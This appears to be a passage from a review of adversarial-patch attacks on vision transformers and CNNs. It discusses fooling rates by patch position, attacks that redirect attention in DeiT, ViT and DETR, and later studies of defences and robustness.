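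The two tests aren't equivalent, because the smaller patch also covers less of the image, while a misaligned patch partly controls up to three more input patches. Both suggest that it matters how much of a single embedding the attacker controls. That finding doesn't favour attention over the embedding as an explanation, because an attacker who controls fewer pixels of an input patch has less room to change either its key or its value.

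### Corners and centre

The full range of fooling rates over the 196 positions also shows the contrast between DeiT's even rates and ResNet's low rates at the centre. The rates run from 45% to 75% on DeiT-tiny and from 42% to 78% on DeiT-small, compared with 17% to 60% on ResNet18 and 9% to 48% on ResNet50.

ResNet18 stayed weakest in the centre even on photographs with objects in the corners. The team ran the opposite test on DeiT-tiny, using photographs with the object in the centre. Its fooling rate averages 74% for the four corner positions and 78% for the four central ones, so even a strong bias towards the centre in the photographs produces only a small difference. Testing each network on both sets of photographs would have made the comparison cleaner.

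Gu and colleagues suggest that DeiT's rates are even across positions because every patch can interact equally with every other. This explanation doesn't require the weights of those connections to depend on the image, as they do in self-attention. Mixer also connects all patches, so it might show the same even pattern without attention. The paper gives no rates by position for Mixer, so the position test is weak evidence about self-attention itself.

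Lovisotto and colleagues found the same contrast when they repeated their attack with the patch in the centre instead of the corner. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Network | Corner, without momentum | Centre, without momentum | Corner, with momentum | Centre, with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 55.1% | 41.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| DeiT-T | 19.8% | 23.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| DeiT-B | 36.0% | 44.2% | 16.8% | 20.9% |
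| ViT-B | 13.5% | 14.5% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

Moving the patch to the centre makes the attack much stronger against ResNet50 but not against most of the transformers. Without momentum, DeiT-B is slightly more accurate than ResNet50 under the central attack but far less accurate under the corner attack. With momentum, ResNet50 is more accurate at both positions. A test with a weak attack and a single patch position could therefore give the wrong ranking.

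### Attacks aimed at attention

The tests so far do not show whether changing the attention weights is enough to make a network fail. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this by designing patches to draw attention towards themselves as well as make the correct class less likely.

When the patch was in the corner and the attack used momentum, adding this aim lowered accuracy from 3.1% to 0.1% for ViT-B, from 1.5% to zero for DeiT-T and from 16.8% to 13.1% for DeiT-B. These figures are for a version that targets the attention of the class token. A version that targets the attention of all patches was less effective than the ordinary attack on DeiT-B, leaving accuracy at 19.3%. Attention weights are therefore a weakness, but the ordinary attack caused most of the drop in accuracy without targeting them.

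Their experiment on DETR, an object detector that combines a CNN with a transformer, gives clearer evidence that redirecting attention can be enough to make a network fail. Here they also tested patches optimized only to attract attention, not to cause wrong outputs. The standard detection score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 54.4 to 2.1 for a version of DETR with a ResNet101. An ordinary attack of the same size reduced it only to 31.8. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image, and the researchers excluded detections that mostly overlapped it, so the detector was missing objects elsewhere.

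The effect varied a lot between networks. For the version with a ResNet50, the scores were 29.5 with the attention-only attack and 34.9 with the ordinary one, and with smaller patches they were almost the same. DETR has a CNN in front of its transformer, and Lovisotto and his co-authors suspect that the CNN's large activations make the transition between the two especially fragile. The DETR results may therefore not apply to DeiT, especially under an ordinary attack.

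Their appendix also helps with a question the gradient maps left open. They repeated their measurement of operator variation in all twelve layers, using 100 photographs instead of one. In DeiT-S, the median ratio of operator variation to the gradient through the values is between 0.03 and 0.05 in the first nine layers, then rises to 0.20 in the last. The gradient through the values is still the larger of the two, but by less near the output. As before, all the photographs were clean.

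Lovisotto and his colleagues also suggest why attention is easy to redirect. Training greatly increases the factor by which a layer can amplify differences between patches when it computes their scores. In the first layer, the largest factor is about 0.8 before training. After training, it is 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B. In a simulation, larger factors allowed smaller perturbations to capture the attention. But DeiT-B is harder to fool than ViT-B, even though its factor is larger in all six layers they list, so amplification alone doesn't predict which network is more vulnerable.

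### Later studies

The attention explanation has since become common background in research on defences. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes adversarial patches as hijacking attention in ViTs or feature maps in CNNs. In *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch*, Guo (2023) only suspects that the weakness is inherent to self-attention. The paper also mentions the reliance on patch-based inputs, so it doesn't separate the effect of attention from that of the embedding.

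Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested realistic patches designed to disrupt the recognition of people. They found that patches made for CNNs also work against ViTs, and that a ViT's resilience depends strongly on the method and amount of pre-training. Patches made for a CNN are not optimised to manipulate attention weights, so a ViT can be vulnerable to patches that don't target them. In Gu and colleagues' tests, 16-pixel patches made for one network fooled another in at most 2.2% of cases. However, they had optimised each patch for a single photograph, so the optimisation did not favour patches that work more generally.

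*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) even reverses the ranking. It combined adversarial patches with noise, which reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to between 1.6% and 3.4%, depending on the type of noise, and that of SqueezeNet, a very small CNN, to below 0.5%. ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny kept much of the accuracy they had with the patch alone. The paper attributes this to global attention, but Swin computes attention inside windows, so global attention can't be the whole explanation.

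Size is another possible reason, since ViT-B/16 has about seven times as many parameters as ResNet-18. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, criticises early claims about ViT robustness for similarly comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller CNNs. The added noise could also favour the transformers, because Gu and colleagues found DeiT more robust to natural corruption than a matched ResNet. The result is therefore compatible with DeiT being easier to fool with an adversarial patch alone.
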